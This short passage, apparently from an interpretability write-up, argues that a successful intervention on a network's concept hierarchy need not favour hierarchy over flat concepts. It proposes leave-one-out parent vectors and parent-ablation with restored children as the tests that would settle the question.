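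A successful intervention can therefore be consistent with a hierarchy without favoring it over a flat set of concepts. Leaving one child out when computing the parent vector would address the averaging problem, and removing the parent while restoring its children would show whether the parent's effect passes through them. No published study of a network's concept hierarchy appears to have done both.
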